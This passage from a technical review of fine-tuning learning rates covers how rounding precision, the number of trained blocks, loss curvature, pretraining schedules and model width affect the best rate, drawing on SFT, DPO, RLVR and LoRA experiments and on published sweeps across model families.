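| SFT, DeepSeek-Coder | BF16 | $3.5\times10^{-4}$ | $6.1\times10^{-5}$ | 5.7 | 5.7 |

SFT used 320,000 examples from the Tülu 3 collection for Llama and about 72,000 coding problems from Magicoder-OSS-Instruct for DeepSeek-Coder. DPO used about 61,000 answer pairs from UltraFeedback. For the Llama models, a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes to the best learning rates at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 blocks gives exponents of −0.90 (FP32) and −0.50 (BF16) for SFT, and −1.00 (FP32) and −0.50 (BF16) for DPO. DPO on the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2, with 24,000 pairs, also roughly followed the rules.

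For RLVR, Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They ran 100 steps, each with 16 sampled answers to each of 128 problems, and chose the learning rate with the highest final training reward. The fitted exponents were −0.80 for FP32 and −0.57 for BF16. These exponents imply that going from one trained block to 32 requires dividing the rate by 16 in FP32 and by 7.2 in BF16, a much smaller difference between the two precisions than the rules predict.

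The FP32 rule therefore overstated the fall about twofold for both DeepSeek-Coder and the RLVR model. The researchers note that FP32 curves are flatter near their best point, so noise can easily change which rate appears best. On such a curve, a rate half the optimum probably raises the loss only slightly. Reusing the one-block rate unchanged is riskier, because the loss rose more steeply above the optimum when more blocks were trained.

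### Tests of the rounding explanation

The best evidence that rounding causes the different exponents comes from changing only the rounding method. Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, so that the average result equals the exact number. A weight a tenth of the way to the next value rounds up one time in ten. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) had already identified rounding to the nearest value as the bottleneck in training done entirely in 16 bits, and tested stochastic rounding as a remedy. When Chen and colleagues used it for SFT on the billion-weight Llama, the best learning rate in BF16 again scaled as about $1/k$, and its values dropped to the level of the FP32 runs.

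Further experiments ruled out some other causes. The $1/\sqrt k$ rule still held when the gradients and AdamW's running averages were kept in FP32, with the weights still in BF16, and in tests that added weight decay. FP16, another 16-bit format with eight times finer spacing than BF16 but a narrower range, also gave roughly $1/\sqrt k$.

The derivation doesn't depend on where the trained blocks are, so their position shouldn't affect the best learning rate. On the 7-billion-weight Mistral model in BF16, the best rate was about the same for the first $k$ blocks, the last $k$ and ten random selections. Position did affect the final loss, which was generally lowest for random selections and highest for the last $k$ blocks.

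For LoRA with random $A$ and FP32 adapter weights, the best learning rate fell as about $1/\sqrt k$, although rounding should have almost no effect there. The researchers suspect that the product of two trained matrices causes this, but they have no derivation. Developers who train adapters therefore can't use the $1/k$ rule, even with a master copy.

### When the precision changes along with the model

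A learning rate tuned at one numerical precision can be wrong at another, even if the number of trained blocks stays the same. In the DPO runs on Llama, the best BF16 rate was eight times the best FP32 rate when one block was trained and 32 times when all 16 were. A developer who tuned DPO on all 16 blocks with BF16 weights and then switched to an FP32 master copy would therefore start at 32 times the best rate, on the same model and data. This could easily happen when moving from a small model on one GPU to a large one on many, if the two training programs store weights differently.

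Developers may not know which arrangement they are using. According to NVIDIA's *precision warnings*, part of its training software, full fine-tuning with PyTorch's standard optimisers uses FP32 weights unless the user chooses a format. Singh audited 12 open codebases for models that control robots and found that nine had a default or documented recipe without a master copy. Four of these recipes trained full weight matrices. Running the code for one model, SmolVLA, showed that 96.6 million of its 99.9 million trainable weights were in BF16, although the code had looked safe when read.

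Singh then trained SmolVLA and a larger model, $\pi_{0.5}$, on simulated object-handling tasks, with and without an FP32 copy. The table shows the success rates.

| Model | Learning rate | Mostly BF16, no copy | FP32 copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | $10^{-4}$ | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA | $10^{-5}$ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | $2.5\times10^{-5}$ | 89.0% | 97.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | $2.5\times10^{-6}$ | 5.1% | 80.9% |

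Cutting the learning rate tenfold did far more damage without the copy, as expected if a lower rate both shrinks the updates and lets fewer survive. Singh compared the two arrangements only at equal rates, so the gaps don't show that BF16 weights are inherently worse. When Chen and colleagues gave each precision its own rate, full-depth DeepSeek-Coder solved 64.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark, at both precisions. The two also reached similar peak rewards in RLVR.

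With a master copy, updates aren't lost, but they can still take effect late. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that, at typical RLVR learning rates, about 99% of the BF16 weights stay the same from one step to the next. This held for models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, so the share of unchanged weights depends more on the learning rate than on model size. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, estimate that the BF16 model lags 50 to 150 steps behind its master copy at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

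Nazemi and colleagues found that this delay slows learning. After four steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 1.16% of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.21% in FP16, and FP16 runs reached a given reward in fewer steps. Doubling the BF16 rate closed the gap, but the model then drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting point at high rewards. Stochastic rounding also closed the gap, with little extra drift. The delay might also help explain the FP32 exponent of −0.80 in RLVR, though nobody has tested this. Those runs lasted only 100 steps, so if their rates were similarly low, many updates would not have reached the BF16 weights by the end.

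### Tuning a large model through its last block

TipSweep tries a set of learning rates on the last block alone, picks the best, and rescales it by the rule for the precision in use. The final run trains all the blocks at the rescaled rate. The search uses the large checkpoint, so it doesn't need a small model as a proxy.

Freezing blocks saves less computation than one might expect. If a forward pass through one block takes one unit of computation and a backward pass takes two, training all 32 blocks of a model takes about 96 units, leaving out the output layer. Training only the last block still takes about 34, because the data have to pass through the 31 frozen blocks. But with a fixed dataset, the frozen blocks produce the same outputs in every trial. Computing and storing those outputs once takes 31 units, and each trial then takes about three.

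Chen and colleagues built two versions of the search for DeepSeek-Coder. One stores the frozen blocks' outputs on disk (337 GiB) and runs on a consumer graphics card with 16 GiB of memory. With BF16 weights, storing the outputs took 3.8 hours, and each candidate learning rate took another 0.6 hours. For five candidates, the total GPU time was about the same as for a full-depth sweep, but about 80% of the work ran on the consumer card.

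The other version keeps several copies of the last block on one large GPU, each with its own learning rate. Every batch passes through the frozen blocks once and then through each copy. The table gives the hours on an H200 GPU with BF16 weights. The savings with FP32 were similar.

| Candidate rates | Search | Final run | Total | Full-depth sweep | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.48 | 2.21 | 7.38 | 3.3 times |
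| 10 | 0.99 | 1.48 | 2.47 | 14.76 | 6.0 times |
| 20 | 1.48 | 1.48 | 2.96 | 29.52 | 10.0 times |

The rescaled rates produced good models. Full-depth training raised DeepSeek-Coder's HumanEval score from 47.6% to 64.0%. Magicoder-DS, which other researchers trained from the same checkpoint on the same dataset, scored 66.5%, but with twice as many passes over the data and a different optimiser and batch size.

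A fairer comparison tests TipSweep's rates against the best rates from the full-depth sweep, using three random seeds and HumanEval+, a stricter version of the benchmark. With FP32 weights, TipSweep's rates averaged 59.3% and the rate with the lowest training loss averaged 60.0%, a difference of one problem out of 164 on each seed. With BF16 weights, TipSweep had chosen the rate with the lowest loss. Another BF16 rate scored 64.0% in the original sweep but only 57.3% and 56.7% with new seeds, so its first result was mostly luck. HumanEval+ scores barely differ between neighbouring rates, so they support TipSweep's choices as good ones but don't confirm the exact exponents.

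The experiments covered models of one to eight billion weights and tested rules only for the learning rate, not for batch size or weight decay. Extrapolating to a much deeper model would magnify the effect of any error in the exponent. For 80 blocks, the $1/k$ rule divides the one-block rate by 80, whereas an exponent of −0.80 would divide it by 33. Starting from a rate tuned with eight trained blocks instead of one would reduce that discrepancy from 2.4-fold to 1.6-fold, but the search would take more compute.

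The method also saves less computation in reinforcement learning. In RLVR, the model generates new answers during training, so the trials don't share a fixed dataset and can't reuse the frozen blocks' outputs. Each trial therefore needs at least a third as much computation as a full-depth trial.

### Trained blocks and model depth

The $1/k$ rule compares runs that start from the same checkpoint, and it doesn't imply that a model with twice as many blocks needs half the learning rate. In the FP32 SFT runs, the best full-depth rate was almost three times higher for the 32-block DeepSeek-Coder than for the 16-block Llama. The two models were trained with different data and schedules, but their best single-block rates also differed by a factor of four, which the rule doesn't predict. The rule also doesn't conflict with O'Neill and colleagues' finding that the best LoRA rate stays flat across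 separate models of different sizes.

Pretraining studies compare models of different depths, but they control how each one starts. *Tensor Programs VI* (2023) extended muP to depth by shrinking each block's contribution as the number of blocks grows and adjusting the learning rate to match. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best learning rate fell from 0.016 to 0.008 as depth rose from 8 to 24 without such a rule, but stayed between 0.014 and 0.016 with the rule. In *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026), Adam's best rate only halved across models of very different depth. A developer who downloads two finished checkpoints can't apply these rules, because pretraining has already fixed how much each block contributes.

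## How curvature and pretraining history limit the step size

Above a certain learning rate, training steps overshoot. The curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights change, largely determines that limit. Curvature depends on an adapter's starting values and on the checkpoint's pretraining, so two models of the same size can need different learning rates.

### The limit in one dimension

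Suppose a model has a single weight $x$ and the loss $L = \tfrac12 h x^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. The gradient is $hx$, so a step of plain gradient descent gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta h x_t = (1-\eta h)\,x_t.$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires $\eta < 2/h$. At $\eta = 1/h$ the weight reaches the minimum in one step. If $\eta$ is between $1/h$ and $2/h$, the weight jumps across the minimum at each step but lands closer to it. If $\eta$ is above $2/h$, the weight jumps across and lands further away. The table shows this for a weight that starts at a distance of 1.

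| Learning rate | Factor, $h = 100$ | Distance after 10 steps | Factor, $h = 400$ | Distance after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.004 | 0.6 | 0.006 | −0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 59,049 |
| 0.021 | −1.1 | 2.6 | −7.4 | 490 million |

A rate of 0.01 is ideal at a curvature of 100 and makes training diverge at 400.

A real model's loss has different curvature in different directions of weight space. These curvatures are described by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda$, called the sharpness, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Because the same learning rate applies in every direction, the sharpness limits it to $2/\lambda$, which can make progress slow in flatter directions. If one direction has a curvature of 100 and another has a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.019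 is barely stable in the first and closes only 1.9% of the remaining distance per step in the second.

Neural network losses aren't exactly quadratic, so exceeding the limit doesn't always ruin a run. The loss may climb for a while until training reaches a flatter region. At a constant learning rate, the sharpness also tends to rise during training until it reaches the limit and then hover there, which researchers call the edge of stability.

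### What Adam changes

Adam's limit differs from that of gradient descent in two ways, as Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, showed. Averaging recent gradients damps the jumping back and forth, which raises the limit by a factor of $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, or 19 at the usual $\beta_1 = 0.9$. Adam also divides each weight's step by $\sqrt{\hat v}$, the typical size of its recent gradients, so the relevant curvature is the Hessian's after the same division. If $P$ is the diagonal matrix of these typical sizes, training becomes unstable when

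$$\lambda_{\max}(P^{-1}H) > \frac{2+2\beta_1}{(1-\beta_1)\,\eta} = \frac{38}{\eta}.$$

In the one-weight example, a curvature of 100 and gradients of typical size 0.001 give a rescaled curvature of 100,000 and a limit of $38/100{,}000 = 0.00038$. Multiplying the loss by ten would leave this limit unchanged, because the curvature and the gradients would both grow tenfold. The same change would cut the limit for gradient descent to a tenth.

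When Cohen and colleagues trained small image classifiers on the full dataset at every step, the rescaled sharpness settled close to $38/\eta$. The ordinary sharpness usually kept rising, because Adam adjusted $\hat v$ to compensate. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that the higher threshold and this adjustment may together explain why Adam tolerates a wide range of settings.

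Weight decay hardly affects the step-size limit in fine-tuning. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, 2026) derived that weight decay replaces $2/\eta$ in the threshold with $2/\eta$ minus the decay strength. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, this subtracts about 0.1 from 200,000.

The same group found a faster way to measure curvature in large models, where calculating Hessian eigenvalues takes too much compute. They take the step the optimiser is about to make, vary its length, and find the smallest learning rate at which the loss rises. This takes five or six forward passes. Two divided by that rate is the "critical sharpness", which increased during the pretraining of OLMo 2 models with up to 7 billion weights. A developer could use it to compare a small and a large checkpoint before fine-tuning, but it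 describes a single step and isn't enough to determine the best rate for a whole run.

### Retuning nine LoRA variants

Differences in curvature can make one fine-tuning method look better than another. Researchers have proposed many variants of LoRA and reported large gains, such as 37.2% on common-sense reasoning for DoRA. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, checked 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together.

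They then retuned plain LoRA and nine variants themselves. They tried learning rates spanning three orders of magnitude on the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 model, and the best mathematics scores of all ten methods lay within 0.84 percentage points of each other. They kept four of the variants for larger models. The gaps between best scores were 0.52 points for Gemma 3 (1 billion weights), 0.43 in mathematics and 1.75 in coding for Llama 2 (7 billion), and 1.81 for Llama 2 (13 billion).

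The Gemma results show that using a learning rate taken from another setup can create an apparent gain. PiSSA is a LoRA variant that initializes the adapter from the strongest components of the pretrained matrix instead of from random numbers and zeros. The table gives average mathematics accuracy at rank 128 and batch size 64.

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA | PiSSA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
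| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 9.1% | 13.7% | +4.6 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | 17.5% | 20.7% | +3.1 |
| $3.6\times10^{-4}$ | 19.7% | 20.6% | +0.9 |
| $6.3\times10^{-4}$ | 20.5% | 19.1% | −1.4 |
| $1.1\times10^{-3}$ | 19.8% | 15.5% | −4.3 |

PiSSA shows a 50% relative improvement at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ but is clearly worse at $1.1\times10^{-3}$. When each method uses its own best learning rate, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, well within the variation between seeds.

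To explain why the best learning rates differed, Lee and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue at the start of training for the five variants that change the starting values. They measured it separately for each adapted matrix in the small Qwen3 model and compared the results with those for plain LoRA.

| Variant | Starting curvature relative to LoRA | Best learning rate lower by a factor of |
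|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 | 1.8 |
| MiLoRA | about 2 | 3.2 |
| PiSSA | about 10 | 10 |
| OLoRA, LoRA-GA | up to 100 | 18.2 |

The best rates fall in the expected order, but they aren't proportional to one over the curvature. Neighbouring rates in the sweep differed by a factor of 1.8, which could explain the small mismatches but not the gap between 100 and 18. Part of the discrepancy may arise because these are eigenvalues of the ordinary Hessian. Larger starting matrices also produce larger gradients, which Adam-type optimisers divide out.

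Curvature at the start of training was a poor predictor of the learning rate at which training became unstable. PiSSA starts in a much sharper region than plain LoRA, so it should diverge at lower learning rates. Yet on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it still scored 27.8% in mathematics and 26.9% in coding at a learning rate of $1.1\times10^{-3}$, where every other method fell to nearly zero on at least one of the tasks. Measuring curvature at the first step can't show how it changes later in the run.

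The best learning rate also depended on batch size. When the batch size on Gemma grew eightfold, from 16 to 128, the best rate rose 5.6-fold for plain LoRA and about 3.2-fold for the four variants. Lee and colleagues describe this as proportional scaling, but the variants' results are closer to a square-root rule, which predicts a 2.8-fold increase.

Their results don't rule out real differences between methods. Even after tuning, PiSSA trailed plain LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks. Lee and colleagues also mention another variant, LoRA-One, whose developers swept the learning rate thoroughly and still reported a gain of about two points. But such gains are far smaller than those often claimed when methods are compared at a single learning rate.

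### Curvature across widths

If curvature limits the learning rate, a rate should transfer between model sizes that have matching curvature. Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, tested this in networks trained from scratch. Under muP, the scaling rules meant to keep the best learning rate constant across widths, sharpness (a measure of curvature) followed nearly the same curve at every width, and the learning rate transferred. Under a scaling in which very wide networks barely change their internal features, sharpness fell with width and the best rate shifted. Under the usual parametrization, sharpness curves also differed between widths, and the learning rate did not transfer.

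Under muP, the training losses at different widths started out similar but drifted apart during training, so the models were not behaving identically. Sharpness also matched across depths under the depth version of muP, even where it stayed below the edge of stability. Matching sharpness therefore seems to matter more than reaching that edge. The evidence is correlational and comes mostly from image models, with some GPT-2 runs on text. None of it concerns checkpoints from different pretraining runs.

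Even under muP, learning-rate transfer can fail when models differ in how easily they fit their training data. As a model grows, its test loss may fall, rise to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit all the data, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. In *Learning Rates Do Not Transfer Across Double Descent* (2026), Kalra and Barkeshli found that the learning rate with the best test performance changes sharply as models grow past this size but stays fairly steady on either side. Weight decay and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the examples) each made transfer more reliable.

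Double descent generally doesn't appear when researchers pretrain language models of increasing size, according to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). It is more likely in fine-tuning, because developers often make several passes over a small dataset that a model can memorise. But when models have billions of weights and the dataset has only a few million tokens, small and large models are probably both past the peak in test error.

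### Longer pretraining makes a checkpoint more sensitive

Two checkpoints of the same size can respond differently to fine-tuning because one was pretrained on more data. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after instruction tuning, compared with the 2.3-trillion-token checkpoint, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on the ARC science questions. That put it at roughly the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint. The researchers tuned the learning rate for each checkpoint, so the drop can't be explained by reusing a rate chosen for a different one.

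"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" reports that longer pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, and attributes this to "progressive sensitivity". In controlled experiments, the researchers pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage to these models.

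Their theory uses a two-layer linear network with $d \times d$ matrices, which learns features one at a time from the strongest to the weakest. If noise of variance $\gamma^2$ then hits every weight, learning the $n$th feature, of strength $\sigma_n$, changes the loss of the noisy network by at least

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma_n - \sigma_n^2.$$

The first term is the extra damage from noise, which can now corrupt the feature, and the second is the benefit of having learned it. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, further pretraining makes the noisy network worse. Larger noise, like a higher fine-tuning rate, makes this happen earlier in pretraining.

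A lower learning rate can compensate for greater sensitivity, but it may also keep the model from learning the new task well. Springer and colleagues therefore argue that the outcome depends on how fast the best learning rate falls as pretraining lengthens. If it falls quickly, more pretraining still improves performance on both the new task and the old ones. If it falls slowly, only the new task improves, and if it stays constant, both eventually get worse. In their small models, fine-tuning on mathematics or code damaged the original language-modelling ability even with a tuned learning rate.

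### The pretraining schedule matters as well as its length

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained on more tokens and also at lower rates. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this decay is a major cause of the sensitivity. As the rate $\eta$ falls, the limit $2/\eta$ rises, and training can move into sharper regions.

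To separate the effect of learning-rate decay from that of pretraining length, researchers examined SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 billion. Both models' developers had held the pretraining rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. An estimate of sharpness, based on how much random noise changed a model's predictions, stayed steady during the constant phase and rose steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. At a fixed fine-tuning rate, a step from a later, sharper checkpoint also behaved like a larger step from an earlier one. A rate that suits a flat checkpoint may therefore be too high for a sharp one of the same size.

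Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Learning rate decay probably isn't the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all their controlled runs and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula that connects curvature to forgetting. If fine-tuning changes the weights by $\Delta$, and $\kappa$ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction, then near a minimum

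$$\text{rise in pretraining loss} \approx \tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa.$$

If one checkpoint is four times as sharp as another in the relevant direction, fine-tuning can move it only half as far for the same amount of forgetting. When the distance is proportional to the learning rate, the rate must be halved, whereas the stability limit for gradient descent would fall to a quarter. A stable run can therefore still erase much of what the model learned in pretraining.

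They tested the idea by changing pretraining. Higher peak learning rates and shorter decay phases both reduced forgetting in small models, even when these changes made the base model worse. For 60-million-weight models, decaying the learning rate over the last 20% of pretraining gave the best base model, but the shortest decay they tried, 5%, gave the best trade-off after fine-tuning on code. An optimiser that explicitly seeks flat regions also helped. Using it for 50 billion tokens of extra training on a billion-weight OLMo 2 checkpoint reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

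Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, removed the decay. They pretrained models with one billion and eight billion weights using several schedules, then fine-tuned each resulting checkpoint at a range of SFT learning rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$. The table compares the constant schedule with the best decaying schedule on each measure. Mid-training is a further stage of training on selected data before SFT.

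| Model | Training before SFT | Change in loss before SFT (nats) | Change in average score after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Standard | +0.071 | +0.3 |
| 8B | Standard | +0.127 | +1.1 |
| 1B | With mid-training | +0.062 | +0.8 |
| 8B | With mid-training | +0.102 | +1.1 |
| 1B | 2 trillion tokens | +0.048 | +0.7 |
| 1B | 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | +0.055 | +1.4 |

The constant schedule gave a worse base model but a better fine-tuned one in all six comparisons. The smallest gain is no larger than the spread between seeds in Tülu 3's 8B runs, so the agreement across all six is more convincing than any single result. In the standard billion-parameter runs, decay left the model two to three times as sharp, and sharper checkpoints tended to score lower after SFT (a correlation of −0.71 across a handful of schedules).

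The best learning rate for fine-tuning also depends on which abilities a developer wants to keep. Kalra and colleagues measured how large a training step could be before the pretraining loss rose. Models scored higher on GSM8K maths problems when steps exceeded that limit, but did better on MMLU's general questions when steps stayed below it. A sweep scored only on the new task will therefore tend to favour a higher learning rate than a sweep that also tests general knowledge.

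### Separating history from size

None of these studies isolates the effect of model size on the best learning rate. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the number of tokens at which the decline begins grew in proportion to model size, the larger model would start to decline at about 17 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-weight model also came from the next OLMo generation, which used a different pretraining recipe.

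Yano and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison of sizes, because their two sizes shared a model design, a dataset and a peak pretraining learning rate, but they compared schedules only within each size. Watts and colleagues matched the number of tokens per weight across models of 20, 60 and 150 million weights and fine-tuned them at learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$. They used those runs to compare pretraining optimisers rather than to track how the best fine-tuning rate changed with size.

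This gap matters for anyone who tunes on the smallest model in a released family. If the developers trained every size on the same number of tokens, the small model saw more tokens per weight. That may make it more sensitive, which would lower its best learning rate. Greater width lowers the large model's best rate, so the two effects could partly cancel when the models are compared. A sweep across released checkpoints measures only their combined result.

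## What sweeps across model sizes found, and the rules fitted to them

Two companies have each run the same learning-rate sweep on many released checkpoints. These sweeps can't separate the effects of width, depth and pretraining history, but they show developers whether a rate that suits the small model in a family also suits the large one. Thinking Machines swept 14 models for *LoRA Without Regret*, and O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten swept nine. Each group arrived at a simple rule, but the rules differ, especially on how much higher LoRA's best rate is than that of full fine-tuning.

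| | Thinking Machines | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 14 Llama and Qwen models | Six Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion weights), three Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion) |
| Data | Tülu 3 | Four sets of 5,000 examples from Baseten's customers |
| Schedule | Constant, no warm-up | Cosine decay |
| LoRA $\alpha$ | 32 | 32, at rank 64 |
| Best LoRA rate | Depends on width and family | 0.001 at every size |
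| LoRA's best rate relative to full fine-tuning | 9.8 times | About 33 times |

Thinking Machines and Baseten both sell fine-tuning services, so both benefit if LoRA looks cheap and easy to tune. Outsiders can check the Thinking Machines result on the public Tülu 3 dataset. For Baseten's data, a model wrote the example answers and revised each one until it passed the customer's own tests, so the examples rarely contradict one another. The best learning rates might differ for noisier data.

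### How much movement the Baseten sweep could have missed

For each model and dataset, O'Neill and colleagues ran 20 LoRA settings (five learning rates at four batch sizes) and eight settings for full fine-tuning. The best evidence that a LoRA learning rate of 0.001 carries over is that, at a batch size of 16, using it everywhere gave an average regret of only 0.0008 nats compared with picking the best rate in the sweep each time. Using $3\times10^{-5}$ everywhere for full fine-tuning gave 0.0048 nats, six times as much but still small.

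The best LoRA rate could still vary with model size, because neighbouring rates in the sweep were about a factor of three apart. If the loss curve is symmetrical, 0.001 comes out best whenever the true optimum lies between roughly 0.00055 and 0.0017. Chen and colleagues' rule predicts a 2.2-fold fall from the narrowest Qwen3 model (width 1,024) to the widest (5,120), which fits inside that range. For example, the optimum could drop from 0.0015 to 0.00067 and the sweep would still give 0.001 at both ends.

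This grid would have shown a much larger shift. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that in pretraining, at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls with the number of weights $N$ as about $N^{-0.54}$. From 0.6 to 32 billion weights, it would fall by a factor of 8.6, and LoRA's best rate clearly did not fall that much. But Zhou and colleagues' pretraining exponent of −0.22 would give a fall by a factor of only 2.4, which this grid could have missed.

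Full fine-tuning is a harder test for the theory, because the $1/n$ rule predicts a fivefold fall over the same widths, more than one step of the grid. O'Neill and colleagues still recommend a single rate, although its higher regret suggests that the optimum did move between some models or datasets. Their fits of loss against model size point the same way. They fitted the curve

$$L(N) = L_\infty + A\,N^{-a}$$

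to the six Qwen3 models. On one dataset, $a$ was 0.51 when every model used the shared rate and 0.33 when each used its own best rate, so the shared rate didn't cost every size the same. Six points give a loose fit, though, and the 95% interval around 0.51 ran from 0.34 to 0.89.

O'Neill and colleagues call the LoRA optimum flat, but they also write that larger models have lower optima. Both could be true if the optimum falls by less than a grid step as models grow, but their data can't show whether it does.

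A smaller independent sweep also found no downward trend in the best learning rate as model size increased. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) tested four learning rates and four run lengths on five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. The best rate was $5\times10^{-4}$ for four of them and $10^{-4}$ for the 4-billion-weight model, which is in the middle of the size range. But $5\times10^{-4}$ was the highest rate tested, so the true optimum may be higher and could vary with size in a way the sweep couldn't detect.

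### Where training broke

The learning rate at which training became unstable shifted more visibly with model size than the best learning rate did. At a learning rate of 0.003, 38 LoRA runs failed to beat the untouched pretrained model, and the table breaks these down by dataset. It also includes a later sweep of a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights.

| Dataset | Qwen3, failures out of 24 | Llama, failures out of 12 | 30B mixture-of-experts, failures out of 4 |
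|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Leasing | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Security | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Docs | 5 | 9 | 0 |

At a learning rate of 0.003, half of the Llama runs failed, including all 16 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 15% of the Qwen3 runs. Qwen3-8B has the same width as Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096, but must have done better, because the six Qwen3 models had only 14 failures in total. So width alone doesn't determine the learning rate at which runs start to fail. Unlike Llama 3 models, Qwen3 models have QK-Norm in their attention layers, which might make them more stable at high learning rates, but the sweep wasn't designed to test this.

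On the 1- and 3-billion-weight Llamas, 24 of the 32 runs at a learning rate of 0.003 beat the pretrained model, so a developer who tuned on one of them could reasonably have considered that rate a bit high but usable. On the 8-billion-weight model, the same rate ruined every run. The recommended rate of 0.001 is only one grid step lower.

Held-out loss may not reveal every problem at high rates. O'Neill and colleagues had the fine-tuned 8-billion-weight models write answers, and excluded four LoRA runs on the docs dataset because they produced so much text without stopping. They list these runs at a rate of 0.001 and call it the largest, but the sweep went up to 0.003, so it's unclear which rate caused the problem.

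### Mixture-of-experts models up to 235 billion weights

O'Neill and colleagues also tried their rule on larger Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models. On the 30-billion-weight model, which activates 3.3 billion weights per token, they ran a full sweep of 112 runs, and the rule held without changes.

They then applied the settings to models with 80 and 235 billion weights, without first testing other settings at those sizes. They ran the 80-billion-weight model eight times, once for each combination of dataset and tuning method. The full fine-tuning runs on both models used a learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$, slightly above what the rule gives. Training worked, and the losses continued the trend of larger models doing better. But they tried only one rate per model and method, so we can't tell whether half or twice that rate would have been better.

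The size trend is also too imprecise to expose a moderately bad learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues found that a mixture-of-experts model fine-tunes roughly like an ordinary model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active weights. For the largest one, that is

$$\sqrt{235.1 \times 22.2} \approx 72 \text{ billion}.$$

Predictions on this basis were off by 0.016 to 0.022 nats on average, compared with 0.021 to 0.073 nats when using the total or active number alone. Even the smaller errors exceed the 0.01 nats that define the basin, so a rate just outside it could have gone unnoticed.

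These tests also don't extend the range of widths. The 30- and 80-billion-weight models have a width of 2,048, and the 235-billion-weight model has a width of 4,096, the same as Qwen3-8B. If width is what lowers the best learning rate, all three should be no harder to tune than models already in the main sweep.

### The Tinker formula

Thinking Machines turned its sweep into a formula for users of Tinker, its fine-tuning service. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, the recommended rate for a model of width $n$ is

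$$\eta = 5\times10^{-5} \cdot M \cdot \left(\frac{2000}{n}\right)^{P},$$

where $M$ is 10 for LoRA and 1 for full fine-tuning. The exponent $P$ is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. Rank does not appear. The table works the formula through for six models and compares the LoRA rates with Baseten's 0.001.

| Model | Width | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | 0.001 divided by the LoRA rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
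| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2,048 | $4.9\times10^{-5}$ | $4.9\times10^{-4}$ | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4,096 | $2.9\times10^{-5}$ | $2.9\times10^{-4}$ | 3.5 |
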